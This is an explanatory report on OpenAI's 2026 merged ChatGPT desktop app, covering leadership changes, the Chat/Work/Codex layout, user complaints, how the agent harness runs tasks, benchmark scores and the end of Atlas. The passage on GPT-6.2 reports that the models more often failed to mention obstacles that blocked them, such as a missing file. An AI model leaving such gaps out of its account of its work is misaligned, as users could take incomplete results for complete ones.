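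This answers the engineering question better than the commercial one. A hospital and a family planning a vacation may be able to use the same agent, but the hospital will also want to limit which records the agent can open and establish who is responsible for its mistakes. Turley's group, which focused on businesses and critical industries, could handle such demands. Sottiaux's team could then keep working on a single product, as long as different industries did not require separate versions.

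The memo's "one unified agentic experience" was also further from completion than the shared engine. Users of the July app still had to choose between Chat, Work and Codex. After OpenAI's developer conference in the fall, Sottiaux said the company would also merge Chat and Work to simplify ChatGPT, according to the Chinese journalist Dong Jing's *“重置之神”Tibo*.

### Simo's departure and Brockman's wider role

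On July 9, the day OpenAI released the app, Simo announced that the illness made it necessary to step down. It had worsened during the leave, and Simo would stay on only as a part-time adviser, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*. CNBC reported that OpenAI did not plan to hire a successor. Brockman would keep the product business, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). Bloomberg, citing Simo's memo to staff, reported that Brockman, Friar and Kwon would divide Simo's responsibilities.

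Lightcap announced his departure in August, and in the same week OpenAI replaced Dresser with Dali Rajic, previously president and chief operating officer of the cybersecurity company Wiz. Dresser had been filling in for both Lightcap and Simo, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence*.

Accounts of Dresser's exit conflict. She wrote on LinkedIn that she had made "the difficult decision to leave", but according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*, Brockman had called her that month to say that her time at the company was coming to an end. The second account is plausible, since public farewells often leave out such conversations. It also fits with an unnamed source telling Axios that insiders saw the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That judgment is harder to accept in Dresser's case, because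 Axios also credited her with helping OpenAI catch up with its competitors.

OpenAI lost several people responsible for safety and ethics that same summer, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Neither had a reported role in the merger, but they left just as OpenAI was offering many more people an agent that could act on their computers.

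Brockman took over the product organization when Simo went on leave. A later reorganization also gave him nearly all of OpenAI's commercial operations, according to Parekh's summary of The Verge. Parekh saw this as a deliberate move toward a company with "one operator". Experts quoted by The Verge saw the number of departures as a warning sign. The product work shows little sign of disruption, since OpenAI released the app roughly when it had said it would.

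In March, OpenAI had planned for Brockman to oversee building the app temporarily while Simo prepared to sell it. By late August, Brockman was in charge of both. Sottiaux, who had neither of the roles announced in March, was running the product day to day. In October he was still leading ChatGPT and Codex, along with a new personal agent platform called Dots, according to nextbigwhat's *OpenAI's head of ChatGPT says most Internet actions will soon be taken* (2026). Responsibility for sales was much less stable, passing from Simo to Dresser and then to Rajic in five months, although winning business customers was one of the main reasons for building the app.

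## How the new desktop app is arranged, and what users made of it

On July 9, Sottiaux's team released the Codex app under the name ChatGPT, with Chat and Work modes added. People on every plan, including the free one, could use all three modes on Mac or Windows. Many who opened it expecting the ChatGPT they knew had trouble finding their conversations, and OpenAI rearranged the app a week later.

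### Chat, Work and Codex

Chat is for questions, web searches and conversation. In Work, an agent carries out longer jobs, such as researching a market and turning the results into slides. Codex is still the mode for programmers, with access to code files and the terminal, the window in which they type commands. Work and Codex share plugins that connect them to services such as Slack and Google Drive. One difference is that Codex shows technical details that Work hides, according to 9to5Mac's Zac Hall, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Today’s the Day OpenAI Fucked Up the ChatGPT Mac App* (2026). Someone preparing a budget probably won't want to inspect each changed line of code, as a programmer will.

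In its first week, the app gave Chat much less prominence than Work or Codex. TechRadar described a menu at the top left that offered "ChatGPT Work" and "ChatGPT Codex" but had no entry for Chat. The technology writer Siegler, in *The ChatGPT "Super App" Sort of Super Sucks*, found that the app started in Work, with the words "Do anything" in the main text box. Chat was in the sidebar, below "New task", "Scheduled" and "Plugins". Clicking on it opened a small box at the bottom of the window, which users could detach into a separate window.

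The built-in browser was in a side panel, hidden until the user clicked a button in the upper right corner. A second panel at the bottom could hold the terminal. The only change Siegler liked was a slider with six settings, from "Faster" to "Smarter". Before, users chose between models with technical names.

ChatGPT's website had a different layout. It opened in Chat, with Work as a second tab and no Codex. Siegler thought the website's layout was much clearer, and OpenAI soon made the desktop app more like it.

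### How the old apps became the new one

The switch was easy for Codex users, who got the new app as an ordinary update. Their chats and projects were still there, the app opened in Codex, and they could keep the Codex icon.

Users of the old ChatGPT app had to follow a prompt to download the new one. OpenAI told them the new app "may install alongside" the old one, which would then be renamed ChatGPT Classic. They could keep using Classic, which OpenAI said would continue to receive model updates, bug fixes and security patches, but might not receive new agent features.

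John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, tried this on three Macs and got none of the results OpenAI described. In *Can Someone Explain to Me How to Get ‘ChatGPT Classic’?* (2026), he reported that the old app never showed the prompt and that its "Check for Updates" command only fetched a newer version of the old app. When he downloaded the new app and ran its installer with the old app open, nothing happened. When he closed the old app first, the installer replaced it and moved it to the Trash, without creating anything called ChatGPT Classic.

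According to TidBITS's *OpenAI Shuffles ChatGPT Apps, Kills Atlas Browser, Improves Voice*, one of Adam Engst's Macs ended up with ChatGPT Classic, but macOS identified it as malware and threw it away. Engst copied the app to another Mac, where it turned into the new ChatGPT on first launch. A TidBITS reader lost the old app after trying the new one, and eventually found it in the Trash. On Windows, the download link still led to the Codex app when The Decoder covered the launch.

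A handful of computers is too small a sample to establish how often the installation went wrong. But Gruber and Engst have far more experience with Mac software than most ChatGPT users, and OpenAI's use of "may" suggests that it could not predict the outcome either. By July 17 OpenAI offered a supported way to install Classic, but the old app's update window was still misleading, Gruber wrote in *OpenAI Starts Cleaning Up the Utter Mess It Made of ChatGPT* (Daring Fireball, 2026). On a Mac that had ever had the new app, the "Install Update" button quit the old app without updating it.

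### Where conversations and files are kept

On the web and on phones, the agent works in the cloud, on OpenAI's servers. In the desktop app, it can also use the files and programs on the user's computer. At launch, according to a company explanation quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), cloud tasks did not appear in the desktop app, and desktop tasks stayed on the computer where the user had started them. Someone who started a task on a phone could continue it on a computer only through the website.

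OpenAI changed this on July 16 and added a cloud version of Codex on September 29. The table shows the arrangement since then, based on OpenAI's migration guide and *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

| Type of conversation | Where the agent or chatbot works | Where the user can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | OpenAI's servers | Web, phone and desktop |
| Work in the cloud | OpenAI's servers | Web, phone and desktop |
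| Work on local files | The user's computer | That computer |
| Codex on local files | The user's computer | The Codex view on that computer; some chats also through the phone app's "Remote" tab |
| Codex Cloud | An isolated workspace in the cloud | Web, phone and desktop |

A local task depends on the computer that holds its files, while a Codex Cloud task can continue when the user's computer is asleep. The "Remote" tab lets a programmer use a phone to check progress and approve actions on a Mac or PC elsewhere. Even for a local task, the app has to send any text the models need to read to OpenAI's servers, where the models run.

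Chat and Work conversations have shared one list, called "Recents", since July 16. Codex has its own view and history. OpenAI did not explain why, beyond saying that Codex's workflows were unchanged. One likely reason is that a Codex thread usually belongs to a particular folder of code and makes little sense outside it. Siegler guessed that OpenAI wanted to avoid annoying programmers. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith had already objected to mixing chats with work, in a post collected in *ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic* (2026): "I don't want my ‘chats’ anywhere near my ‘work’."

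Another user commented there that memories of one-off conversations should not influence work projects. ChatGPT has a setting that limits a project's memory to conversations within that project, but the Work agent is not available in projects that use it.

### The first week's complaints

Users complained most loudly about Chat. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI tweaks chat access in the ChatGPT app for Mac*, the floating chat window gave no access to a user's existing conversations or Projects, which are folders for related chats and files. A Hacker News commenter called it a "tiny, unsearchable popup window". A Windows user with more than a year of Projects could not find any of them in the new app. One person found a list of past chats after opening the chat box in a separate window, but could not delete any of them.

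These conversations were still on OpenAI's website, but people who use ChatGPT partly as an archive had lost a basic function of the desktop app, so their objection was more than a dislike of change.

Engst asked why OpenAI had not made Chat the default, since all ChatGPT users have chats, whereas about five million people used Codex and nobody yet used Work, which was new. Starting everyone in Work served OpenAI's aim of introducing ChatGPT's users to agents, but it inconvenienced people who only had a question.

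Users also struggled to see how the modes differed. Siegler found that he could ask an ordinary question in Work and get the usual kind of answer, much as in the old app, except that the conversation was now called a task. He had first thought "ChatGPT Work" was a version sold to companies. Evans, who had doubted the refocusing in March, asked what distinguished a project, a task and a chat, and why only chats had "a crappy floating window". Federico Viticci, the founder of MacStories, considered the problem industry-wide, because Anthropic's Claude app also separated chat, office tasks and code. He thought Anthropic, whose app opens in chat, had handled the split slightly better on its first attempt.

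Gruber objected mainly to OpenAI's switch from a native Mac app, written specifically for Apple's system, to one built with Electron, a framework for making desktop programs from web technology. Each Electron app includes its own browser engine. This lets developers use largely the same code on Mac and Windows, but the app takes up more space and may not behave like other Mac programs. Gruber measured the old app at 159 MB and the new one at 1.5 GB.

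Electron explains only part of the difference in size. The previous Codex app, also built on Electron, was 723.7 MB by Engst's measure, about half the size of its successor. Engst thought code from Atlas probably explained much of the rest. Despite the new app's size, several commenters found it quicker to respond than the native one, including on Windows, although Siegler thought it was slower and noted that it used a lot of memory.

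The old app had problems too. Months before the merger, Pike (2025) wrote in *Link* that many people had trouble copying text from it and that it kept filling new chats with old input. One of the July commenters said ChatGPT Classic did not deserve the praise it was getting, and listed memory leaks and a sidebar that closed by itself.

Writing in *Link* in July, Pike (2026) called the new app's first release clumsy but defended the choice of Electron as "the least-bad way to coordinate a massive team on a rapidly changing product". This fits OpenAI's wish to stop maintaining several versions of the same software. OpenAI released a Linux preview on August 14, five weeks after the Mac and Windows versions. Building a separate native app for each system would have made that harder. The Linux version could use the built-in browser but could not yet control other programs.

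Most of this evidence comes from people who write about Apple products or comment on technical sites, and who care more than most users about native software. Gruber acknowledged that only a small fraction of ChatGPT's billion users had the Mac app. But the complaints about missing chats and Projects did not depend on taste, and OpenAI accepted them almost immediately.

### What OpenAI changed on July 16

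Sottiaux acknowledged the criticism the day after the launch, and promised to put chats and Projects back in the sidebar and make the difference between Work and Codex clearer. OpenAI released the changes for all plans on July 16. Digital Trends' *OpenAI patches ChatGPT desktop after user backlash over its recent redesign* (2026) reproduces Sottiaux's post announcing them, in which he described the new app as one "which we didn't get totally quite right on the first try".

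Users could now choose between ChatGPT and Codex in the main menu. Within ChatGPT, a switch at the top of the window let them choose Chat or Work, as on the website. Their old conversations and Projects appeared in the sidebar, and they could start either kind of conversation inside a Project.

These changes dealt with the complaints about the chat window and the missing history, and the gap between cloud tasks on different devices. They only partly resolved the confusion over modes, because although Chat was easy to find again, users still had to decide whether a request belonged in Chat or Work. OpenAI did not change the app's size or its use of Electron.

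Siegler, in *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT ChatGPT Again*, praised OpenAI for acting quickly and called the app usable again, but thought the company had rushed the first version while trying to copy Claude. 9to5Mac still found the interface confusing. Engst thought it was better "while still being confusing". Gruber asked how OpenAI could have released the app without syncing in the first place.

Gruber wanted OpenAI to go back to separate programs, ChatGPT for chat and Codex for agents. He argued that ChatGPT had a billion users and Codex only a few million because ChatGPT was simple and built around one idea. He compared the two to Apple's video editors, iMovie for beginners and Final Cut Pro for professionals. Siegler found this persuasive but recognized that two apps would take more work to maintain.

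### Space, Pages and Slides

OpenAI kept adding to the app through the autumn. The largest change to the layout was Space, introduced on September 29. People can use it to keep a project's documents and files and share them with others. Space replaced the Library, ChatGPT's store of saved files, for subscribers who had access to the new feature.

Pages, introduced the same day, are documents within Space that several people can edit together. Users can write the text themselves or ask ChatGPT to revise it or add charts. Each person uses their own ChatGPT account, and sharing a Page does not reveal anyone's private chats. On October 16 OpenAI added Slides for presentations, which people can also edit together. From the desktop app, users can open the presentations in PowerPoint or Keynote.

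These features make the app more useful for office work, because several people usually need to edit an agent's draft before it is finished. Only eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise customers can use them. Those customers also have to distinguish Space from Projects, which remain separate, even though a team could reasonably keep the files for a product launch in either.

The September update also added dots, which are agents that keep working between conversations. Users can create them in the desktop app or on the website. By October, eligible subscribers could choose between Chat, Work, Codex and a dot, and organize their material in Projects or Space.

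### The end of ChatGPT Classic and the test of a merged mode

In July, commenters on Hacker News predicted that an app called "Classic" would not last. In early November, OpenAI displayed a banner in ChatGPT Classic on Mac and PC saying that the app would stop working on January 30, 2027 (Loupia, 2026, *ChatGPT Classic va disparaître au profit de la nouvelle application d'OpenAI*). Users' conversations will carry over to the new app.

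Classic will have lasted less than seven months under that name. In July OpenAI had said only that nobody needed to move "at launch", so setting a closing date did not break a promise. It had also given an assurance about model updates, but AppleInsider's *ChatGPT Classic app getting killed off, in favor of desktop app* (2026) noted that Classic had not received a new model for some time. 凤凰网's *OpenAI将停用旧版ChatGPT Classic应用，合并聊天和工作标签页* (2026), a Chinese report based on 9to5Mac, said Classic had also become less reliable because OpenAI's newer models depended on features of the new app, such as the choice of reasoning level.

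The same report described an email from OpenAI telling users it would soon test a version with Chat and Work in one interface. Some months earlier, Brockman had conceded that the new layout was a little confusing and said he hoped to remove the Work tab by the end of the year. Mangalam (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience* that users of the merged version would be able to ask questions and hand over tasks without changing tabs.

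By late November, OpenAI had started testing the merged version with a small group of Pro subscribers, according to Techkoll's *Open AI testar sammanslagna Chat- och Work-flikar i Chat GPT* (2026), which relayed a summary of a TechCrunch article. Chat and Work share a single usage meter in this version, and OpenAI warned that heavy users might reach their limits sooner. Some subscribers had complained. On November 29, the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran still described a test with selected Pro users, and OpenAI had about a month left to meet Brockman's goal.

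### Whether separate modes are a mistake

Separate modes can help people understand, before they start, what the software may do and whether it will use up a limited allowance. A user who stays in Chat does not expect ChatGPT to rearrange the files on a laptop, while one who switches to Work is asking an agent to act. Since August, OpenAI has given free users unlimited text chats, but Work and Codex share a limited usage allowance that longer tasks use up faster.

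The distinction also helps employers, because administrators can more easily decide whether to allow a named mode than something ChatGPT might do during any conversation. When OpenAI brought Work to the web and phones, it left the mode off by default for Enterprise and education customers during a two-week preview so that administrators could decide.

In practice, though, users could not learn these things reliably from the modes. The name "Work" suggested office tasks, but the mode differed from Chat in that an agent could act. OpenAI then added features that let users get things done from Chat too, so they could no longer assume that Chat only answered questions. Since August, people have been able to find and book a restaurant table from Chat through services such as OpenTable, using a search that Work does not include. Since October, Pro subscribers have been able to have several agents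 work on parts of a task at once in Chat.

People also often don't know at the start how large a job will be. A user may ask for a reasonable travel budget, then want the figures in a spreadsheet, then want it updated each week. If the modes are separate, that user has to predict the third request or switch partway through. This is the best argument for combining Chat and Work. It applies less to Codex, because its users generally know they are writing software, and they need tools that would clutter the screen for anyone else.

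Most of the critics in July wanted ordinary chat back in a prominent place, and some wanted it in a separate app, so their complaints do not show that people wanted a merger. A single text box could satisfy them if a simple question still gets a quick answer and uses little of their allowance. The shared meter is the weak point of the version now in testing, because users lose the warning that they are about to use more of their allowance. OpenAI could replace that warning by having ChatGPT estimate the usage and ask for confirmation before it turns a question into a long task. Work already asks for confirmation before it completes a payment or a reservation.

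## How the agent inside the app carries out a task

Work and Codex look different on screen, but the same harness, the program around the model, runs the agent in both. OpenAI's engineers described in detail how it works in January and February 2026, when Codex was still mainly a tool for programmers. Their description should also broadly apply to Work, which OpenAI says has Codex technology built in. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) reports that at its developer conference in September, OpenAI listed the harness as the framework behind Codex, Work and dots.

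### The agent loop

A task starts with a request from the user. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that the harness places this request at the end of a much longer text, the prompt, which it prepares for the model. The prompt also contains:

- general instructions on how to work, which OpenAI writes for each model
- a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it accepts
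- rules on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask for permission
- any standing instructions from the user
- the name of the folder in which the agent is working

The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. For example, a tool call may name the command-line tool and give a command for displaying a file. The model only produces text, so the harness runs the command. It then adds the tool call and the file's contents to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which chooses the next action.

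The cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a message without requesting another tool. The harness then ends the turn and returns control to the user. The final message may be a report or a question, but the main product is often the files the agent created or changed.

The loop lets the agent recover from mistakes. If a command fails, the error message goes into the prompt like any other result, and the model can try something else. But the turn ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the work is finished. In OpenAI's racing-game demonstration, further prompts made the model look for what was missing. An office worker who sends a single prompt asking for a report may have to check it for gaps themselves.

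A second program, the App Server, connects the loop to the apps that people see. Chen (2026), in *Unlocking the Codex harness*, writes that OpenAI first built Codex for the terminal, then created the App Server to run the same agent inside the code editor VS Code without rewriting the loop. An app sends the user's request to the App Server, which replies with a stream of updates as the agent writes a message, runs a command or edits a file. The app only has to display them. The App Server also saves each conversation so the user can close the app and return later. When an action needs approval, the App Server sends the app a request and pauses the turn until the user answers.

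This separation helps explain how OpenAI could turn a coding app into an office app in a few months, since it could design a new screen without changing the loop.

### Keeping a long task in the model's memory

A language model does not remember earlier requests by itself, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation at every step, including the files the agent has read and the results of its commands. The conversation and the model's reply must together fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once. According to the developer site Tenten, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens. That is enough for several long books, but an agent that opens large spreadsheets and web pages for hours can still fill it.

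The agent resends the whole conversation with each request, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total number of tokens sent. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, for example, the hundredth request contains 100,000 tokens, and all hundred requests together contain about 5 million.

OpenAI avoids most of the repeated calculation through prompt caching, which lets its servers reuse earlier work on the unchanged part of a prompt. With caching, the model in the example would process only about 100,000 new tokens in total. Caching works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, so the harness adds new text at the end and avoids editing what came before. If the user switches folders during a task, the harness adds a message about the new folder instead of changing the earlier message. Bolin writes that an early version of Codex listed tools from outside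 services in an inconsistent order, which prevented caching and made the servers process the prompts again.

When the conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. At first, users had to start compaction themselves, and the model wrote an ordinary summary. Codex now does it automatically, and the shorter version includes an encrypted item that preserves some of the model's understanding of the conversation.

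OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT-6 Astra* that compaction could leave out why a fix had failed or how a part of a program behaved, and introduced another method. The model keeps notes as it works and carries them into each new context window. It can also search the earlier windows for details missing from its notes. If a user said at the start to leave the Berlin office out of every total, the agent could find that instruction hours later, but only if it searched for it. OpenAI released the method as an experimental setting in Codex and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

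The newer model also makes better use of a full window. One of OpenAI's tests hides eight similar passages in a long conversation and asks the model for a particular one. In conversations of roughly 500,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI offered in July.

### Dividing a task between agents

The App Server runs a separate session of the loop for each thread, each with its own context window. If one agent researches competitors while another cleans up a sales spreadsheet, the pages the first agent reads do not take up space in the second agent's context window.

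Several agents can also share the work on one request, as in the GPT-6 Pro update to Chat in October. According to OpenAI, the user can follow their progress in the conversation and open each finished part to check what that agent did.

Splitting a task among several agents saves the most time when the parts are independent. For example, five agents can each study one competitor and return a page. Having five agents prepare sections of one budget is riskier, because each may assume a different exchange rate or treat the same invoice differently. Someone then has to reconcile the results, and a coordinating agent may see only what the others returned.

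### Files, plugins and the screen

The agent acts most directly through commands and files. It supplies a command, a folder and often a time limit, and the harness returns whatever text the command prints. One command can run a program that handles many files, so the agent can read a thousand documents or convert a folder of images this way. Commands fail, usually with an error message, when a file is missing, the computer lacks the right software or the agent doesn't have permission. A command that runs successfully on the wrong file, such as last year's version, is more dangerous because it produces no error.

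The agent uses plugins to get information held in other services. ChatGPT can choose a plugin automatically, or the user can type "@" and the name of the app. The model fills in a structured request, such as a Slack search with a search term and a date range, and the service returns messages, records or confirmation of a change. Plugins have also covered Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar since October 27.

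A plugin can do only what its maker built it to do and what the user's account allows. If the user cannot see a private Slack channel, the agent cannot search it either, and its results may look complete when they are not. The sandbox that restricts Codex's commands does not cover tools from outside services, which must enforce their own limits.

Computer use is for programs that the agent cannot reach in either of these ways. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent, the 2025 product that Work has since replaced, explained the basic method. The software takes a screenshot, the model uses it to decide where to click or what to type, and another screenshot shows the result. ChatGPT agent could fill in forms and navigate websites without any special connection to them.

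This makes computer use the most widely applicable method and also the most fragile. A plugin can return an exact account balance, but an agent looking at a screen has to find the balance and read it correctly. A pop-up may cover the button it needs, or a program may take longer than expected to load. Performing many small actions also takes time. OpenAI updated the harness in September to speed up computer use, and said the updated harness and Astra together completed tasks on Mind2Web, a set of tests on websites, 1.9 times as fast as before.

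VentureBeat reported in April that the agent could use other programs in the background while people kept working, but only on Macs at launch.

A single task may need all of these methods. To prepare a customer report, the agent could get recent emails through a plugin, export figures from an old accounting program by clicking through its menus, and run a script to combine the emails and figures. The export is the step most likely to go wrong, so a user with limited time might check those figures first.

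### Tasks that start without a new request

Scheduled Tasks let the user write a request for the agent to carry out later. The agent can do the job once, repeat it at set times, or watch for a change. OpenAI's examples include checking several dashboards each morning and revising a presentation when feedback arrives by email. At the chosen time, the app starts the usual loop with the saved request.

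In April, Codex gained the ability to return to an existing thread with the earlier context intact and to schedule further work for itself over days or weeks, according to Neowin's *OpenAI expands Codex beyond coding with computer use, memory, and plugins*. This suits jobs that involve waiting, such as sending a draft to a colleague and checking for comments the next day.

Since September 29, supported plugins have also been able to notify ChatGPT when something happens in another service, so the agent no longer has to keep checking for changes. The user describes which events matter and what the agent should do about them, such as summarizing new information in a particular channel.

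Unattended tasks fail in ways that a person at the computer would quickly notice. A website may have logged the user out overnight, or a colleague may have renamed the column that the agent is supposed to read. A step that uses a program on the user's computer cannot run while that computer is off. The agent may also have a question when nobody is there to answer it. OpenAI says that Astra in Codex can ask and keep working on anything that does not depend on the answer. If no reply comes, it makes reasonable assumptions on minor points but waits for the user on important ones, which works only if the model can tell the two apart.

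### Why code is useful for office work

A short program can create or change an ordinary spreadsheet file, which is a structured collection of cells, formulas and formatting. Slides have a similar structure, and a web app is itself code. A coding agent can therefore produce all three by writing code.

Code also makes calculations more reliable. A language model can easily make a mistake if it adds up 5,000 payments by writing out an answer. If it writes a short program instead, the computer does the arithmetic. The program also records the method, so someone can check which payments it included, correct an error and run it again next month.

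The agent can test its work much as a programmer tests software. It can check that departmental totals add up to the company total, or compare every figure on a slide with the spreadsheet behind it. It can also turn the slides into images and look for text that runs off the edge. OpenAI's Sites feature turns a request into a web page or small web app that users can test inside ChatGPT. An agent with a browser can try the buttons too.

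These checks are much better at finding errors of form and arithmetic than errors of judgment. A program can check that a chart matches its data, but it cannot easily tell whether the chart answers the question the manager meant to ask. Software developers often have tests that a correct program must pass, but there is no such test for a good marketing plan.

By July, more than 1 million of Codex's weekly users were using it for work outside software development, according to OpenAI. In September, OpenAI wrote that customers had used Astra to find discrepancies in financial statements. This task suits code well because checking whether two documents give the same figure has a definite answer.

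### An illustration: a month-end budget variance

A budget variance is the difference between what a department planned to spend and what it spent. The following example uses an invented company and invented figures. A finance manager asks Work to compare June's spending with the budget, explain any department that is more than 5% over, and prepare a spreadsheet and three slides. The manager has opened a folder containing the budget and a list of payments exported from the accounting system.

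| Step | What the model requests | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A list of the files in the folder | A budget spreadsheet and a payments file |
| 2 | The headings and first rows of both | The budget uses department names, but the payments file uses codes |
| 3 | A search of Google Drive for the codes | A list that matches codes to departments |
| 4 | A program to add up the payments and compare them with the accounting system's total | Payments of $1,197,400 against a total of $1,179,400 |
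| 5 | A search for repeated payments | An $18,000 marketing invoice that appears twice |
| 6 | A new calculation without the duplicate | Matching totals, with marketing at $236,000 against a budget of $200,000 |
| 7 | A Slack search for the reason | A message saying that a $30,000 conference moved from July to June |
| 8 | A program to create the spreadsheet and slides, and images of the slides | The files, with one chart label cut off |
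| 9 | A correction and new images | Slides with every label visible |

The model then writes its closing message, saying that marketing is 18% over budget and that no other department has passed the 5% limit. If the duplicate invoice had stayed in, the agent would have reported an overrun of 27%. It found the duplicate because it could compare its total with a separate one from the accounting system.

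The explanation is harder to check. The conference accounts for $30,000 of the $36,000 overrun, so the closing Slack message should say that $6,000 remains unexplained. If the message attributed the whole overrun to the conference, the spreadsheet would still be correct, and the manager would have to read the message to notice the mistake.

OpenAI's finance team uses Work for a similar process. Work finds the source data, moves it into Excel or Google Sheets, reconciles it, makes slides and verifies the results. OpenAI says this cut the time for month-end closing and forecasting from days to hours. The claim is plausible for work with so many repeated steps, but OpenAI sells the product and gives no error rate.

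### Scores on computer and office tests

OpenAI published test results for GPT-6 Astra when it released the model on September 3. The table compares them with results for GPT-5.6 Sol and the highest score OpenAI listed for a Claude model from Anthropic.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Highest Claude score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% (Opus 5) |
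| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% (Opus 5) |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 92.7% | 76.9% | 87.3% (Fable 5) |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 40.9% | 30.5% | 34.7% (Fable 5) |

OSWorld tests agents on jobs in desktop programs. OpenAI used the part of the test that works offline and counted partial credit. Astra scored 72.6%, but an agent could score well by completing most steps of every job without finishing any, so the score doesn't show how many jobs Astra finished. The share of finished jobs would be more useful to someone who needs a complete report.

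ScreenSpot-Pro tests a narrower skill, finding the right button or other element in a screenshot of professional software. Astra's high score suggests that locating things on the screen is no longer the main difficulty. Its much lower score on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, suggests that completing a whole job correctly is still hard. Even so, Astra more than doubled the earlier model's result on that test.

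OpenAI ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, and warned that results in ChatGPT could differ slightly. It reported each model's best score across all effort levels. Most people may get worse results, because they will not choose the slowest, most thorough setting for every request. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that one of OpenAI's own tests of economically useful work was missing from the launch.

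The software around a model, called its harness, can affect a score as much as the model does. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model copes with unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI said its harness changed two settings to reflect real use better, and that the changes did not specifically target the test. ARC-AGI-3 has little to do with office tasks such as preparing budgets or slides, but the 37-point gap is a good reason to evaluate the model and harness together, and it supports OpenAI's decision to concentrate on one harness.

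In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which lets subscribers do more within their limits. But in two tests the new models failed more often than earlier ones to mention obstacles that had blocked them, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions in Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. In the budget example, an agent with this fault might silently leave out a department whose payments file was missing, and the manager could assume the total was complete.

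The agent has become faster as well as more accurate. In OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Codex Cloud and dots

A local task stops when the user's computer goes to sleep, because the harness runs on that computer and cannot carry out the next command. Running the harness on a server avoids this.

OpenAI had already done this for programmers in the web version of Codex before the merger. As Chen described it in February, a server set up an isolated workspace with a copy of the code and ran the App Server inside it. The agent kept working if the user closed the browser tab, and the user could reconnect later to catch up.

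The Codex Cloud release of September 29 extended this arrangement to the desktop and phone apps. Programmers can prepare an environment with the code and tools a project needs, then reuse it for later tasks. The environment contains only what they have put there, so the agent still can't access a file saved only on the laptop.

Dots, introduced the same day, extend the idea to ongoing work of any kind. A Scheduled Task starts at a set time or after a specific event, while a dot keeps track of a goal between conversations. The user connects the apps the dot needs and decides what it may do without asking. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, and each has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI also announced specialist dots that companies can set up for jobs such as accounting, marketing and legal work.

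At launch, OpenAI gradually rolled out dots to adults with Pro or Business Premium subscriptions, but not to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. On October 28, it began letting American Pro subscribers exchange text messages with their dots, which can also text first when there is something relevant to report.

Shipper (2026) tested a dot for several days for *Vibe Check* in the technology publication Every. The dot sorted incoming emails and Slack messages, started and managed other ChatGPT threads, and kept working with the laptop closed. While Shipper was rebooking a flight, the dot warned, without being asked, that the new time clashed with a meeting request in an unread Slack message.

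The dot was also unreliable. It lost messages, often had trouble with permissions and often could not connect to the app's built-in browser. Both Shipper and the dot became confused about whether the dot should work on its own computer, in the main thread's browser, or in another thread it had started. The separate computer keeps a dot running when the laptop is off, but it is also another place where a file or login may be missing. Shipper came to use the dot more readily than new Codex threads, but advised most people to wait a week or two for OpenAI to fix the faults.

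## What became of the Atlas browser

In March, OpenAI planned to merge Atlas with ChatGPT and Codex. By the end of the summer, it had retired Atlas and replaced it with a browser for its agent inside the desktop app and an improved extension that brings ChatGPT into Google's Chrome. OpenAI did not transfer Atlas users' bookmarks or history.

### How Atlas worked

OpenAI built Atlas on Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). Chromium could already fetch nearly any web page, run its code and display it, so OpenAI's engineers could concentrate on adding ChatGPT.

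Atlas ran its interface separately from Chromium, the engine it was built on, according to an engineering post OpenAI published in October 2025. Browsers based on Chromium usually run their buttons and menus in the same process as the core of the engine. In Atlas, a native Mac program drew the tabs, address bar and sidebar, while Chromium ran as a background service through a layer called OWL (OpenAI's Web Layer). The two programs exchanged messages. When a user clicked a link, the Mac program passed the click to Chromium, which supplied the new page to display. This design let the Atlas window appear before Chromium had finished starting and keep responding if Chromium froze. It also let most of OpenAI's engineers change the interface without rebuilding Chromium, which is slow.

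In agent mode, Atlas's agent worked from pictures of the page, but a browser may draw a drop-down menu in a small separate window outside the page. Atlas added these menus to the pictures so that the agent could see them.

OpenAI built Atlas's interface with Apple's tools, so a Windows version would have needed a new one. The Codex app, built with Electron, already ran on Mac and Windows. This difference may be one reason OpenAI's browser reached Windows only as part of the ChatGPT app, although the company gave other reasons for closing Atlas.

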